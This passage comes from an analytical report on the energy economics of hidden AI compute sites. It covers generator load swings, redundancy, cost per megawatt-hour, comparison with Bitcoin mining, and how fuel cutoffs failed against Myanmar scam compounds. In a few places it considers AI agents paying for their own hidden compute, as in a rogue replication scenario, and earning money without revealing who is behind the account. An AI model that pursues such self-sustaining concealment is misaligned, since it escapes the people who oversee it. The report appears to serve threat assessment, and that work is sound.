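A diesel or gas site needs little energy storage to do the same. Spreading a 560 kW drop over 30 seconds means absorbing 2.3 kWh, a small fraction of an electric car battery's capacity. The site's battery has to be much larger than that only because it must charge and discharge at hundreds of kilowatts.

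Jensen and colleagues at Stanford built a 10 kW prototype that sits between the supply and a rack of computers. Capacitors and inductors absorb the fastest changes in power, and a battery handles those that last for seconds. The parts cost $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, so parts for the 1 MW site would cost about $350,000, very little beside the value of its chips. Jensen and colleagues' aging model suggests the battery would last about 60 years on a measured H100 load and about a decade on a harsher one, because each swing uses so little of its capacity. Piller, however, argues that constant rapid cycling wears batteries out.

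An ordinary battery container with grid-forming inverters would be easier to buy than a research prototype. It would protect the generator from swings in the load, but the cables between the battery and the racks would still carry those swings.

Capacitors alone store too little energy to cover most pauses. Those in Nvidia's GB300 racks last about 60 milliseconds, so Nvidia combines them with controls on the chips' power. The earlier GB200 also lets an operator limit how fast each chip's power rises or falls and set a minimum power level. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of full power on their measured training load, energy use rose by 10.5%. At the 1 MW diesel site, the same increase would take about 680 liters of fuel a day and cost about $340,000 a year at the untaxed December price, enough that a battery would pay for itself in about a year.

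H100s lack the power floor, but an operator can fill the pauses with useless calculations. Choukse and colleagues' program, Firefly, monitors each chip and starts multiplying matrices whenever activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but a fault in the filler program can crash the training job too. In one of Jensen and colleagues' tests, their battery system used 19% less energy than filler computation. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which Oracle chose partly because it was quick to install on existing machines.

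Capping the chips' maximum power reduces the swings without using extra fuel, but it slows training, usually by a smaller percentage than the power falls. If each H100 drew at most 400 watts and still fell to 140 during a pause, the swing at the 1 MW site would shrink from 560 to 260 kW, which is within the range of safe steps in Yang and colleagues' simulation.

The operator could also plan for swings in load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes simulations in which software substantially reduces frequency deviations by predicting the load one second ahead and adjusting the batteries in advance. Yang and colleagues' method can check an hour of planned load in 1.2 seconds. A hidden operator controls both the computers and the generators, so it doesn't need the cooperation between customer and provider that such planning requires in a commercial cloud.

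### Oversized generators and low load

More generator capacity allows larger load steps because it adds spinning mass and spare power. In the baseline version of Yang and colleagues' simulation, one generator set can handle a pause and restart of 196 kW, so three identical sets sharing the load should manage about 590 kW. That would be enough for the 1 MW site, but each set would run at only about a sixth of its capacity.

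Diesels run badly at such low loads. The cylinders stay too cool to burn all the fuel, and the pressure in them is too low to push the piston rings firmly against the walls. Unburned fuel and soot collect in the exhaust as a black, oily liquid, a problem mechanics call "wet stacking". Some of the fuel leaks past the rings and thins the oil. Over time, hard deposits glaze the cylinder walls, and the engine burns more oil and loses power.

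Operators generally try to keep diesels above about 30% load. Running an engine hard for several hours clears mild deposits, but glazed cylinders need an overhaul. A site can also add a "load bank", a set of large electric heaters that keeps the engine's load up but wastes fuel. A small battery avoids the problem by letting a single engine run at a steady, efficient load.

### How much a spare generator helps

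S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes that a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, is down 2% of the time for unplanned repairs and 7% for planned maintenance. A site with one such unit would have power 91% of the time. If a site has several units that stop independently and can each carry the full load, the formula used earlier for gas generators gives the following.

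| Units | Availability | Hours without power per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 788 |
| 2 | 99.19% | 71 |
| 3 | 99.93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 99.993% | 0.6 |

In *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a white paper from the turbine maker GE Vernova, Chaaban, Hart and De Simone reach the same numbers of units for availability targets of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%.

The result for two units is too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes times when both are in maintenance, which the operator would schedule to avoid. With separate maintenance times, one unit is in maintenance 14% of the time, and the other has about a 2% chance of being broken during that time. Including the rare hours when both break down, the site would be without power for about 30 hours a year, less than half the figure in the table.

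Contaminated fuel, a heat wave or a switchgear fault can stop both generators at once. If such shared causes account for a tenth of unplanned downtime, they add 17.5 hours of outage a year, and a third generator would not prevent them. Two generators bought together also come due for overhaul at the same time.

One engine failure can also cause another. CIMAC notes that when one of several engines stops, the others take a sudden load step while already carrying a higher load. If two diesels share 1 MW equally and one fails, the other must take on another 500 kW at once, more than any of the safe steps in Yang and colleagues' simulation. A battery could supply the shortfall for a minute while the remaining engine increases its output. Software could also shed part of the load. In a Phoenix field test described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), software alone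 cut an AI cluster's power by 25% for three hours.

These downtime figures describe a large power plant. Routine services on a diesel generator take hours, so planned work should take up less than 7% of the year unless the generator needs an overhaul.

### Saving work before the power fails

A training job that loses power loses everything since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other data needed to resume. Saving more often reduces that loss but interrupts training more often. If a save takes s minutes and the power fails every M minutes on average, the best interval is approximately

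√(2 × s × M)

If each save takes one minute and the power fails once a week, the best interval between saves is about 142 minutes. Saves and repeated work would each take about 0.7% of the time, so weekly blackouts would waste about 1.4% of the computing, plus the hours without power. A battery that could run the 1 MW site for five minutes, about 83 kWh, would allow a final save and avoid most of the repeated work.

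The chips sit idle while a checkpoint is saved, so the load drops. The smoothing equipment has to handle that drop as well.

An outage wastes even less work during inference, because the site loses only the requests in progress and the time it takes to reload the model from its own drives. A hidden operator without paying customers therefore loses only slightly more than 1% of its computing if the power supply works 99% of the time.

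### Running the site with few technicians

Software can handle much of this without anyone on site by capping the chips' power draw, scheduling checkpoints and starting the spare engine. After a blackout, it can restart the cooling first and then the computers in small groups, so that the restart doesn't trip the generator again. AI agents could plausibly write and run such software, but they would need a person to replace a clogged fuel filter or a failed inverter.

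The time a mechanic takes to arrive makes a large difference. A generator that breaks down after every 1,000 hours of running and takes 20 hours to repair is down 2% of the time. If the repair takes five days because the only trusted mechanic lives far away, it is down 11% of the time. With two generators that fail independently, the time when both are down rises from about 3 hours a year to about 100. If a technician comes only once a month, a spare inverter on a shelf is of little use, so the operator would have to install spares in advance, connected and ready to start automatically.

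## Cost per megawatt-hour and what AI operators can afford to pay

Generators, batteries and mechanics cost money as well as fuel, so a fair comparison of power sources has to include all of them. The usual measure is the levelized cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost of a power system divided by the energy it delivers:

levelized cost = sum of C_t ÷ (1 + r)^t, divided by the sum of E_t ÷ (1 + r)^t

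C_t is the money spent in year t, E_t is the energy delivered that year in MWh, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors expect. If an operator buys all the equipment at the start for a price K, and running costs stay the same every year, the formula simplifies to

cost per MWh = (K × a + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly MWh, with a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where n is the number of years the site runs. At a discount rate of 7%, which Newkirk and colleagues use, a is 0.086 for a site that runs for 25 years, 0.244 for five years and 0.381 for three. A site that closes after three years therefore has to recover more than four times as much of its equipment cost each year as one that lasts 25.

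### Prices for each source

The table combines figures from three published studies with estimates for the 1 MW site. The small-turbine figure, the local grid prices and the solar figures with 99% uptime come from Newkirk and colleagues' model, though two of the solar figures (for the desert and the US average) also rely on the earlier calculations. S&P Global priced the 627 MW gas plant and the solar system of the same size. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026), which compares nine ways of powering an AI data center on site, provides the remaining two figures, for a grid connection and for a "complete site" on gas.

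| Source | Size and place | Fuel price | Uptime | Cost per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | Large customer, Houston | – | Over 99.9% | $55 |
| Grid | Large customer, southeastern California | – | Over 99.9% | $185 |
| Grid, with prices raised by data center demand | US data center | – | Over 99.9% | $92 |
| Large gas plant | 627 MW, West Texas | Under $5 per million BTU | 91% | $61 |
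| Large gas plant, complete site | US data center | Delivered price | Grid on standby | $114 |
| Small gas turbines | 10–20 MW, eastern Colorado | $7.70 per million BTU | 99% | $250–300 |
| Engines on flare gas | 1 MW | Free | About 99% | $90–180 |
| Diesel | 1 MW, near a paved road | $5.20 per gallon | About 99% | $420–460 |
| Solar and batteries, sized for average days | 627 MW, West Texas | – | No target | $130 |
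| Solar and batteries | 100,000 chips, West Texas | – | 99% | $270–330 |
| Solar and batteries | 50,000 chips, California desert | – | 99% | About $170 |
| Solar and batteries | US average | – | 99% | About $410 |

The diesel and flare-gas rows use rough assumptions about equipment and service costs. The diesel estimate includes $1.5 million for two generators, tanks and switchgear, plus $25 per MWh for oil, filters and overhauls. The flare-gas estimate includes $3.5 million for two engines, gas treatment and a small diesel backup, plus the same $25 per MWh for service. The lower end of each range is for a site that runs for ten years, and the upper end is for one that runs for three. If the gas equipment cost twice as much, the ten-year figure would rise from $90 to about $145 per MWh.

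### Why the studies disagree

In West Texas, power from S&P Global's solar system costs $130 per MWh, while power from the system modeled by Newkirk and colleagues costs $270 to $330. The second system costs more mainly because it has to carry the full load in 99% of hours, which brings its cost to something like $22 million per megawatt of load. S&P Global's design costs about $7.9 million per megawatt of load, for 4.3 MW of panels and 14 MWh of batteries. That equipment would cost nearly the same at Newkirk and colleagues' prices, so equipment prices explain almost none of the gap. S&P Global sized its system from average values and acknowledges that it would fall short during several days of weak sun, or when snow stayed on the panels.

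The gap is a little wider than it looks, because S&P Global gives its costs in 2028 dollars and Newkirk and colleagues give theirs in 2022 dollars. Converting the higher figure, from Newkirk and colleagues, to 2028 dollars would raise it by perhaps a fifth.

Cost estimates for gas power differ mainly because of plant size, fuel price and what each study counts. About half of S&P Global's $61 per MWh is the cost of building the plant, which leaves roughly $31 for fuel and upkeep. The plant burns about 6.4 million BTU per MWh, so S&P Global must be assuming gas at less than $5 per million BTU. That is plausible in West Texas, but at the Colorado price of $7.70, power from the same plant would cost at least $18 more per MWh. The $61 estimate is also for a single plant that is down 9% of the time.

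Curcio finds that a large gas plant can generate power even more cheaply, at $47 per MWh, but that the complete site pays about $114. This includes standby charges, which a utility collects for keeping capacity ready in case the customer's own plant stops. Grid power is cheaper at $92, even after allowing for data centers pushing up the grid price. An islanded site has no utility and pays no standby charges, but it has to buy its own spare generators. The $114 is therefore a better guide than $47 or $61 to what reliable gas power costs a large site.

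None of these plants is close in size to a hidden one. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, gas power in Colorado costs about $150 per MWh less at the largest sites, which have a design load of 320 MW, than at the smallest. Gas becomes as cheap as direct-current solar at around 30 MW.

### Engines on nearly free gas

Newkirk and colleagues modeled only turbines and left piston engines to future work. In their small plants, each $1 increase in the price of gas per million BTU adds $11.60 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. At $7.70 per million BTU, fuel accounts for about $89 of the total cost of $250 to $300 per megawatt-hour. With free gas, a megawatt-hour would still cost $160 to $210, because most of the cost is the plant itself.

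That remaining cost depends on a scaling rule. The model starts from the price of a reference plant and increases construction cost with capacity to the power of 0.67, so a plant a tenth of the size costs 2.1 times as much per megawatt. This rule is standard engineering practice for turbine plants, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a 1 MW gas engine, which factories make in quantity and deliver by truck.

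Engines also use less fuel. The turbines' $11.60 implies they burn about 11.6 million BTU per MWh, while a 38%-efficient engine burns 9 million. Over ten years, the engines assumed above would cost about $150 per MWh on pipeline gas at $7.70, and about $90 on free gas. If these assumptions are roughly right, a small engine plant is much cheaper than Newkirk and colleagues' turbines at any gas price, and engine efficiency hardly matters at a flare.

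The gas may not stay free, because a producer who learns what the site is worth can ask for a share. Each dollar charged per million BTU would add $9 per MWh to the cost of power. Even at $10 per million BTU, several times what US producers usually get for gas, the power would be far cheaper than power from diesel.

### A site that might close early

Commercial studies spread the cost of panels over about 25 years. A hidden operator might lose the site to a raid long before that, which changes the ranking. The next table uses the same assumptions, with $14 million of equipment for the all-solar desert site. The hybrid has about 6 MW of panels (in line with Reinhardt's 500 MW example), 16 MWh of batteries and a diesel generator that supplies 10% of the energy. The figures include no resale value for the equipment, and the all-solar figures leave out cleaning and repairs.

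| Site runs for | Flare gas | Diesel | Desert solar | Desert solar with 10% diesel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $180 | $460 | $610 | $490 |
| 5 years | $130 | $440 | $390 | $330 |
| 10 years | $90 | $420 | $230 | $210 |

Desert solar becomes cheaper than diesel after about four and a half years at the untaxed December price of diesel, or after more than nine years at the pre-war price. An average US location needs about 2.4 times as much solar equipment, so diesel would still be cheaper there after ten years.

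An operator rarely knows how long a site will survive, but can treat the risk as a higher discount rate. With a one-in-five chance each year of losing everything, power from a solar site built to last 25 years would cost about $540 per MWh, between the three-year and five-year figures. An operator who expects a raid is therefore better off with a power source that has a low upfront cost, even if its fuel is expensive, while one confident of staying hidden can afford solar.

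### What a megawatt-hour of computing is worth

At about 1 kW per chip, a megawatt-hour runs 1,000 H100s for an hour. At the rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, that is $2,400 worth of computing. They treat the rental price as the minimum value of a chip-hour because a company that gets less from its own chips would do better to rent them out.

The hourly price of renting an H100 has risen since May 2025, though not steadily. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, puts it at $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. It attributes the rise to companies renting H100s because they could not get enough newer chips. By mid-October, one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*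 (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November, so the price has probably dropped again.

The transaction price is the best of these because buyers don't have to pay advertised prices. At $2.74, a megawatt-hour powers $2,740 of computing, and the 1 MW site's chips would rent for about $24 million a year. The power bills below assume the site runs for five years, except for the grid row, which uses Curcio's price.

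| Power for the 1 MW site | Cost per MWh | Yearly bill | Share of rental value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | $92 | $0.8 million | 3% |
| Engines on flare gas | $130 | $1.1 million | 5% |
| Engines on pipeline gas at $7.70 | $190 | $1.7 million | 7% |
| Desert solar with 10% diesel | $330 | $2.9 million | 12% |
| Desert solar | $390 | $3.4 million | 14% |
| Diesel near a paved road | $440 | $3.9 million | 16% |
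| Diesel delivered at the cost of a remote Afghan outpost | $1,120 | $9.8 million | 41% |

Even the last of these leaves more than half of the rental value. If the chips were already paid for, diesel would have to cost about $38 a gallon to use up all the income.

The margin is much thinner, however, once the income also has to pay for the chips. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and brings in about $40 billion a year, or $50 million and $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) checked the income figure against contracts that data center companies had disclosed. The figure matches what customers pay for commitments of only three to six months, while five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million per megawatt a year.

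Spread over five years, the building cost comes to about $10 million a year before any return to investors. The lowest contract would not cover that. The cloud company Nscale's average of $13.45 million a year would leave $3.45 million, or about $390 per megawatt-hour, for power, staff and everything else. Diesel costs $440 per megawatt-hour, so using it would mean a loss. The best contracts would still leave a few million dollars a year after paying for diesel.

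An AI operator can easily afford diesel when chips are scarce or when it already owns them, but not on every long-term contract. In a competitive market, a company with a $3.9 million power bill would gradually lose customers to one paying $0.8 million. This price gap is one reason commercial data centers use diesel mostly for backup.

Waiting for cheaper power can cost an operator more than using expensive power now. A thousand idle H100s lose $2 million of rental value a month, so an operator who waits four months for solar panels instead of starting on diesel within weeks loses more than a year of diesel would cost. Newkirk and colleagues compare solar with a slower grid connection in the same way, and find that solar is the better choice at the median US location if an hour of H100 time is worth more than $1.61.

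### The value of uptime

The same arithmetic puts a price on reliability:

value of better uptime per MWh = gain in uptime × value of the computing a MWh supports

Raising uptime from 90% to 99% adds 9% of the year. At $2,400 per megawatt-hour, that is worth $216 for each megawatt-hour, which Newkirk and colleagues round to about $200. For the 1 MW site, the gain is around $1.9 million a year. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9% of the year and is worth a tenth as much.

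Newkirk and colleagues compared these values with the cost of extra panels and batteries in each US climate zone. Going from 90% to 99% was worthwhile everywhere except Seattle, but going from 99% to 99.9% was not worthwhile anywhere.

The result is different for generators because a spare one covers long outages as well as short ones. Each diesel generator at the two-generator site costs about $750,000, including its share of the tanks and switchgear, or $183,000 a year over five years. If each is available 91% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, adding a second generator raises the site's uptime to 99.19% and saves almost $2 million of computing a year. A third raises uptime to 99.93% and saves another $178,000 a year, so it roughly pays for itself if no shared fault stops all three at once.

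A hidden operator may value its computing at less than the market price. At 50 cents per chip-hour, the second generator would still save about $360,000 a year, twice what it costs. The third would save only $32,000 and wouldn't be worth buying.

### Why Bitcoin miners need free gas

Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes. They measure their income as "hashprice", the daily payment for a machine that makes a quadrillion hashes a second (one petahash per second, or PH/s). CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

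hashprice = (new coins + fees per block) × blocks per day × Bitcoin price ÷ the whole network's hashing power

Miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block and the network produces about 144 blocks a day. Transaction fees add less than 1%. When more machines join, each one earns a smaller share.

A machine's efficiency is the energy it uses for a trillion hashes, in joules per terahash. One PH/s is 1,000 terahashes a second, so a machine that uses E joules per terahash draws E kilowatts for each PH/s and consumes 0.024 × E MWh a day. Therefore

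revenue per MWh = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × E)

Hashprice was at a record low of $19.04 on December 6, 2026, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). Belov compares two machines from the same manufacturer, a newer one that uses 13.5 joules per terahash and an older one that uses 23. The table shows what each would earn at that price and at three earlier ones. The March figure is a monthly average from Luxor (2026), the mining company that coined the term hashprice.

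| Date | Hashprice | Newer machine, per MWh | Older machine, per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | $49 | $151 | $89 |
| March 2026 (average) | $31.27 | $97 | $57 |
| November 30, 2026 | $25.70 | $79 | $47 |
| December 6, 2026 | $19.04 | $59 | $34 |

The fuel for a megawatt-hour of diesel power costs $371 at the untaxed December price. The newer machine would earn that much only if hashprice were about $120, more than six times its current level, so an operator burning full-price diesel could not plausibly claim to be running a Bitcoin mine.

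A miner who already owns an engine at a flare gets the gas free and pays only about $25 per MWh for service, plus a little for backup fuel, so either machine can keep running. But the income no longer covers the cost of a new engine, even one that lasts ten years. It did cover that cost at June 2024 prices, at least with the newer machine, and Crusoe was then running a large mining business on flare gas.

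Subsidized fuel can work the same way. At Libya's official price of a few cents a liter, diesel power costs about $33 per MWh in fuel and service. The newer machine earns enough to cover that, and the older one barely does. In Pennsylvania, Stronghold Digital Mining ran its machines on waste coal and received state tax credits for burning it. Greenidge Generation, in upstate New York, mined with power from its own plant on ordinary pipeline gas, but it started around 2020, and for much of the following year hashprice was more than ten times what it is now. In cases like these, miners can afford to run a generator when the fuel is almost free, when a government pays part of the bill, or while a boom lasts.

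Some large Bitcoin miners are moving into AI, which pays better. H100s earn about 46 times as much per megawatt-hour as the newer mining machine, and even the lowest-paying of the five-year AI contracts earns about 19 times as much. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the network's hashing power had fallen by about 12% from its 2025 peak by late July, while several large miners signed AI contracts worth billions of dollars, including Hut 8, which had $26.6 billion of them.

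This comparison between miners and AI operators leaves out the price of their machines. About 270 of the newer mining machines use a megawatt. At a few thousand dollars each, they cost perhaps $1 million to $2 million, while AI chips that use the same power cost tens of millions. A miner therefore loses little when an unreliable power supply shuts the machines off. An AI operator has far more money tied up in hardware, so it can afford more expensive power and has more reason to pay for a reliable supply.

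### When the operator can't sell the computing

A hidden operator may be unable to rent out its chips without revealing them, so it would have to pay its diesel bill of $3.9 million a year without rental income. A government could pay from a secret budget. A criminal group would need another source of income, and so would AI agents that had to support themselves, as in METR's rogue replication scenario.

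The 1 MW site holds 62 copies of a one-terabyte model, so diesel power costs about $7 an hour for each copy. If each copy does the work of 50 agents at once, each agent has to earn about 14 cents an hour to cover electricity. Any agent that can do useful paid work online could easily earn that, though Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made nothing in four attempts in the test described earlier. Getting paid without revealing who is behind the account could be harder than doing the work.

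The operator could also sell a model's output through a front company. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that rented H100s can produce a million tokens from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, for $0.27 if they are always busy. H100s rented for roughly $3 an hour around that time, which implies that diesel power would cost about 4 cents per million tokens. Here too, the power bill is a minor obstacle compared with finding customers.

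Old chips weaken the case for expensive power, but less for running some models than for training. An A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, needs about 1.8 times as much energy as an H100 for the same training, judging by the two chips' nominal speeds and power ratings. Training on A100s with diesel power at $440 per MWh would therefore cost as much in energy as training on H100s with power at nearly $800 per MWh. The extra energy use is smaller when running a "sparse" model such as gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Memory speed often limits this work, and an A100 has about 60% of the H100's memory speed at a little under 60% of its rated power.

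A100s are also still in demand. Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of the listed A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March, and that the spot price had risen by 20%. It calculated that A100s produce gpt-oss-120b's output more cheaply than H100s at current rents, although that comparison combines tests with different software setups. An A100 draws about 0.7 kW including its share of cooling, so diesel power for it costs about 30 cents an hour, well below what A100s have rented for in recent years.

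Anyone who can rent chips has little financial reason to build a hidden site. Renting 1,000 H100s for a 30-day training run would cost about $2 million. An operator who bought the chips would spend about $270,000 on diesel for the same run, but perhaps $30 million on servers and networking. Owning the hardware would become cheaper than renting after about 18 months on diesel power, only two or three months later than on grid power.

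Curcio describes on-site power as a way to buy access, not cheaper electricity, and that applies even more to hidden sites. The operators with the most reason to pay for a hidden site are those whom cloud companies would refuse or report, and those who already have the chips. For an operator with stolen or smuggled chips, power may be the largest remaining bill. Using flare gas instead of diesel would save such an operator about $2.7 million a year, a strong reason to accept the trouble of dealing with whoever controls the well.

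## How fuel and equipment supplies are cut off, and what happens then

An operator who can pay for diesel still needs someone to deliver it, and a government or an armed group can try to stop the deliveries. No hidden AI site is publicly known to have been cut off this way. The closest comparison is a group of scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand. Thailand has cut off their power twice. Mali is a larger-scale example, where militants have been attacking fuel convoys since September 2025.

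### Thailand's first cutoff, in 2023

The compounds are around Myawaddy, a town in Karen State across a narrow river from Thailand. Criminal companies, many of them Chinese-run, use the compounds to defraud people online, often with trafficked workers. The larger ones cover more than 100 hectares and run thousands of computers and phones day and night. The Border Guard Force (BGF), a militia allied with Myanmar's military government, controls most of the area and protects many of the compounds. For years the compounds ran largely on electricity from Thailand.

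In 2023, at the request of Myanmar's embassy, Thailand stopped supplying electricity to two of the best-known sites, Shwe Kokko and KK Park. Both switched to generators and kept growing, according to *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025), an investigation by the activist group Justice For Myanmar. More than a hundred new structures appeared at Shwe Kokko's main development between December 2022 and December 2024, and more than 20 appeared at KK Park in 2024. Satellites recorded much more light at night from both sites in mid-2024 than in early 2019, and the 2023 cutoff had little apparent effect on the light at Shwe Kokko. Night light is a crude measure because it comes from streets and windows, not computers, but a site that has lost most of its power is unlikely to get brighter.

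This was a weak test because the compounds had other supplies. Some Thai electricity was still crossing the border nearby. Myanmar's grid had increased its deliveries to Karen State from about 20 MW in 2019 to 58 MW in 2022, although they began to fall in 2023. The generators ran largely on Thai fuel. Justice For Myanmar saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had sold fuel to a BGF officer's business that supplied the compounds with electricity.

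Brunwasser reports in *Final crackdown?* that the cutoff also didn't last long. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, an anthropologist at Chiang Mai University, told Brunwasser that Thai institutions had failed to coordinate, and that both the BGF and some Thai authorities made money from the compounds and wanted the power back.

### The wider cutoff of February 2025

On February 5, 2025, Thailand disconnected five power lines supplying 20.37 MW to Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). This time it also cut internet links and stopped fuel exports. Brunwasser lists 11 banned products, including generators, engine oil, batteries, inverters and solar panels, so the ban covered most of what an operator would need to run a diesel or solar site.

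A Radio Free Asia reporter filmed the lights on in Shwe Kokko that same night and found business going on as usual, apparently powered by generators.

Fuel was harder to replace. Within days, Myanmar's military government was also holding back supplies from the interior, residents said in Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta blocks fuel to eastern border scam center town*. More than 40 fuel trucks were stuck at one checkpoint. If each carried 35,000 liters, they held enough to run the 1 MW reference site for seven months. The price of fuel nearly doubled to 10,000 kyat a liter in Myawaddy and reached almost 20,000 kyat in Shwe Kokko before supplies there sold out.

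Radio Free Asia converts 10,000 kyat to $5. At that rate, and if diesel cost the same as other fuel, the two prices come to $1,350 and $2,700 per MWh. The second is about the income from renting out the chips that a megawatt-hour would power. Street traders gave roughly twice as many kyat to the dollar at the time, so the real cost may have been about half as much. Even that would have been well above the American record of September 2026.

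The cutoff cost Thailand little. Electricity sales to the five areas brought in about 600 million baht ($17.8 million) a year, and the defense minister said scams cost the country 80 million baht a day. By that figure, a year of lost sales equaled about a week of scam losses. The cutoff hurt ordinary residents of Myawaddy more, because many businesses there needed fuel to pump water. Residents outside the town center had already been without grid power since fighting damaged a substation in December 2023.

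### How the compounds got fuel again

The shortage eased within months. In July 2025, a senior Thai police officer admitted that smugglers were severely undermining the cutoff by bringing in fuel and satellite internet equipment (The Nation, *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout*, 2025).

Petchkaew's *The world's cyber scam hub in Myanmar gets even dirtier* has the best description of how the compounds kept running, based on interviews with workers later that year. A worker at the Yulong Bay Park compound was surprised that anyone would ask about outages. Rows of large generators ran in rotation to power the offices 24 hours a day, while those in the residential area stopped from 5 to 8 a.m. for service and refueling. Workers spoke of more than a hundred generators in a single town or large business, but Petchkaew could not check that number.

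Petchkaew identified some of the generators in Shwe Kokko as 450 kVA machines with built-in tanks of 200 to 250 liters. At 75% load, a generator of this size produces about 270 kW and burns around 70 liters an hour. The tank would therefore last about three hours, not the more than 30 that Petchkaew reports, so each machine needs either a larger external tank or a crew that refills it several times a day.

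A smuggler whom Thai police caught with 30 barrels of diesel said he had paid about $1 a liter and could sell it for up to $2.50 across the river. The fuel for a megawatt-hour costs $270 at the first price and $675 at the second. If the barrels were ordinary 200-liter drums, he was carrying 6,000 liters, slightly less than the 1 MW site burns in a day. Before the cutoff, Shwe Kokko had an 8 MW power station. Replacing all its output with diesel would have taken about nine such loads a day. That seems feasible, since the Thai side of that stretch of river has more than 50 piers.

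Thirty drums of engine oil, by contrast, would last the 1 MW site almost a year. A ban on oil, filters or spare parts therefore does little to stop an operator who has a smuggler, but under a fuel ban the smuggler would have to make repeated deliveries.

Thailand's ban on generator exports did not stop generators shipped through the country. The honorary president of the local chamber of commerce told Petchkaew that the generators had come directly from China or other countries as transit cargo. Customs rules exempt such cargo from inspection if it crosses Thailand in sealed containers.

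The compounds also used less power because diesel was expensive. Shwe Kokko looked dim from the Thai side of the river, and its casinos had stopped setting off fireworks. At $2.50 a liter, diesel for a constant 8 MW would cost $47 million a year. That is about a quarter of the $192 million in annual profit that the United States Institute of Peace estimated for Shwe Kokko, so the compounds could still afford the fuel.

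### Power cuts compared with raids

The 2025 cutoff coincided with a large release of workers, but lack of power is unlikely to have caused it. The Star's *Portable internet helps Asia scam centres bypass blackouts* calls the cutoff a success that freed some 7,000 people from 29 countries. However, the BGF handed over the first 61 the day after the cutoff, when generators were already running. China was pressing the militia, and Thai investigators were seeking arrest warrants for three of its senior figures. The militia probably released people to relieve this pressure, which the cutoff had increased. In July, the Thai police officer thought as many as 100,000 people might still be working in the compounds.

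*Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports satellite evidence that the industry kept growing. The research group C4ADS found construction or expansion since January 2025 at 14 of the 21 compounds it examined around Myawaddy. Solar panels had also begun to appear, where earlier images examined by Justice For Myanmar had shown none on the compounds' roofs. Some operators apparently responded to the fuel cutoff by trying to depend less on fuel.

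KK Park kept operating through two power cutoffs, but a raid had a much faster effect. Myanmar's army announced the raid on October 20, 2025, and spent the following weeks blowing up and bulldozing buildings. The site could not operate normally with soldiers inside, and by December 4 its streets appeared empty, though most of the buildings were still at least partly intact.

The raid closed KK Park, but the business continued. One company moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a nearby compound. About 1,500 of KK Park's tens of thousands of workers left through official channels in Thailand, and the whereabouts of the rest were unknown.

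In June 2026 the military government said it had demolished 56 buildings in Shwe Kokko, but a resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said they were empty shells that the scammers had abandoned long before. In July, residents described a scam industry that was slightly smaller but still active, with large-scale construction outside Shwe Kokko, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar's Myawaddy Despite Junta's Staged Crackdowns*.

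Then artillery and suicide drones struck south of Myawaddy, forcing the companies there into land held by a second militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), as Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* reported in September. On November 27, government troops entered three compounds in Myawaddy and detained more than 150 workers, and Thai forces arrested another 41 who had crossed the river (Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026)).

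Much of this comes from residents and from news outlets sympathetic to the government's opponents, who have reason to call its raids fake. But people attribute the 2026 moves to shelling, drones and political pressure, not to a shortage of fuel or power.

### How AI clusters differ from scam offices

Scam offices need much less electricity than AI hardware does. Petchkaew describes one with about 500 workers. If each worker's computer, phones and share of the air conditioning use 250 watts, a rough guess, the office needs about 125 kW. The 1 MW site would need eight times as much power and smuggled fuel.

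A power cut also disrupts an office less than a data center, and an office is easier to move. Phones and laptops have their own batteries, and staff can make up lost hours on the next shift. They can carry most of the equipment out by hand. The 1 MW site has 125 servers that weigh about 130 kg each, or 16 tons in total, plus cooling and power equipment. A modular data center can travel by truck, but it needs a crane and a new site with power.

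In other ways, the AI site has an advantage. It needs only a few technicians and can slow its chips when fuel runs low, while a compound has to supply water, food and air conditioning to thousands of people, some of whom try to escape.

The largest difference is that the compounds were never hidden. Thai residents could hear the generators across the river, and both governments knew where they were. The compounds survived because an armed group protected them and officials on both sides of the border profited. Their history suggests that a protected site can get fuel despite a cutoff aimed directly at it. A hidden site with no protector would have to rely on secrecy, which would not help in a nationwide fuel shortage.

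### Mali's fuel blockade

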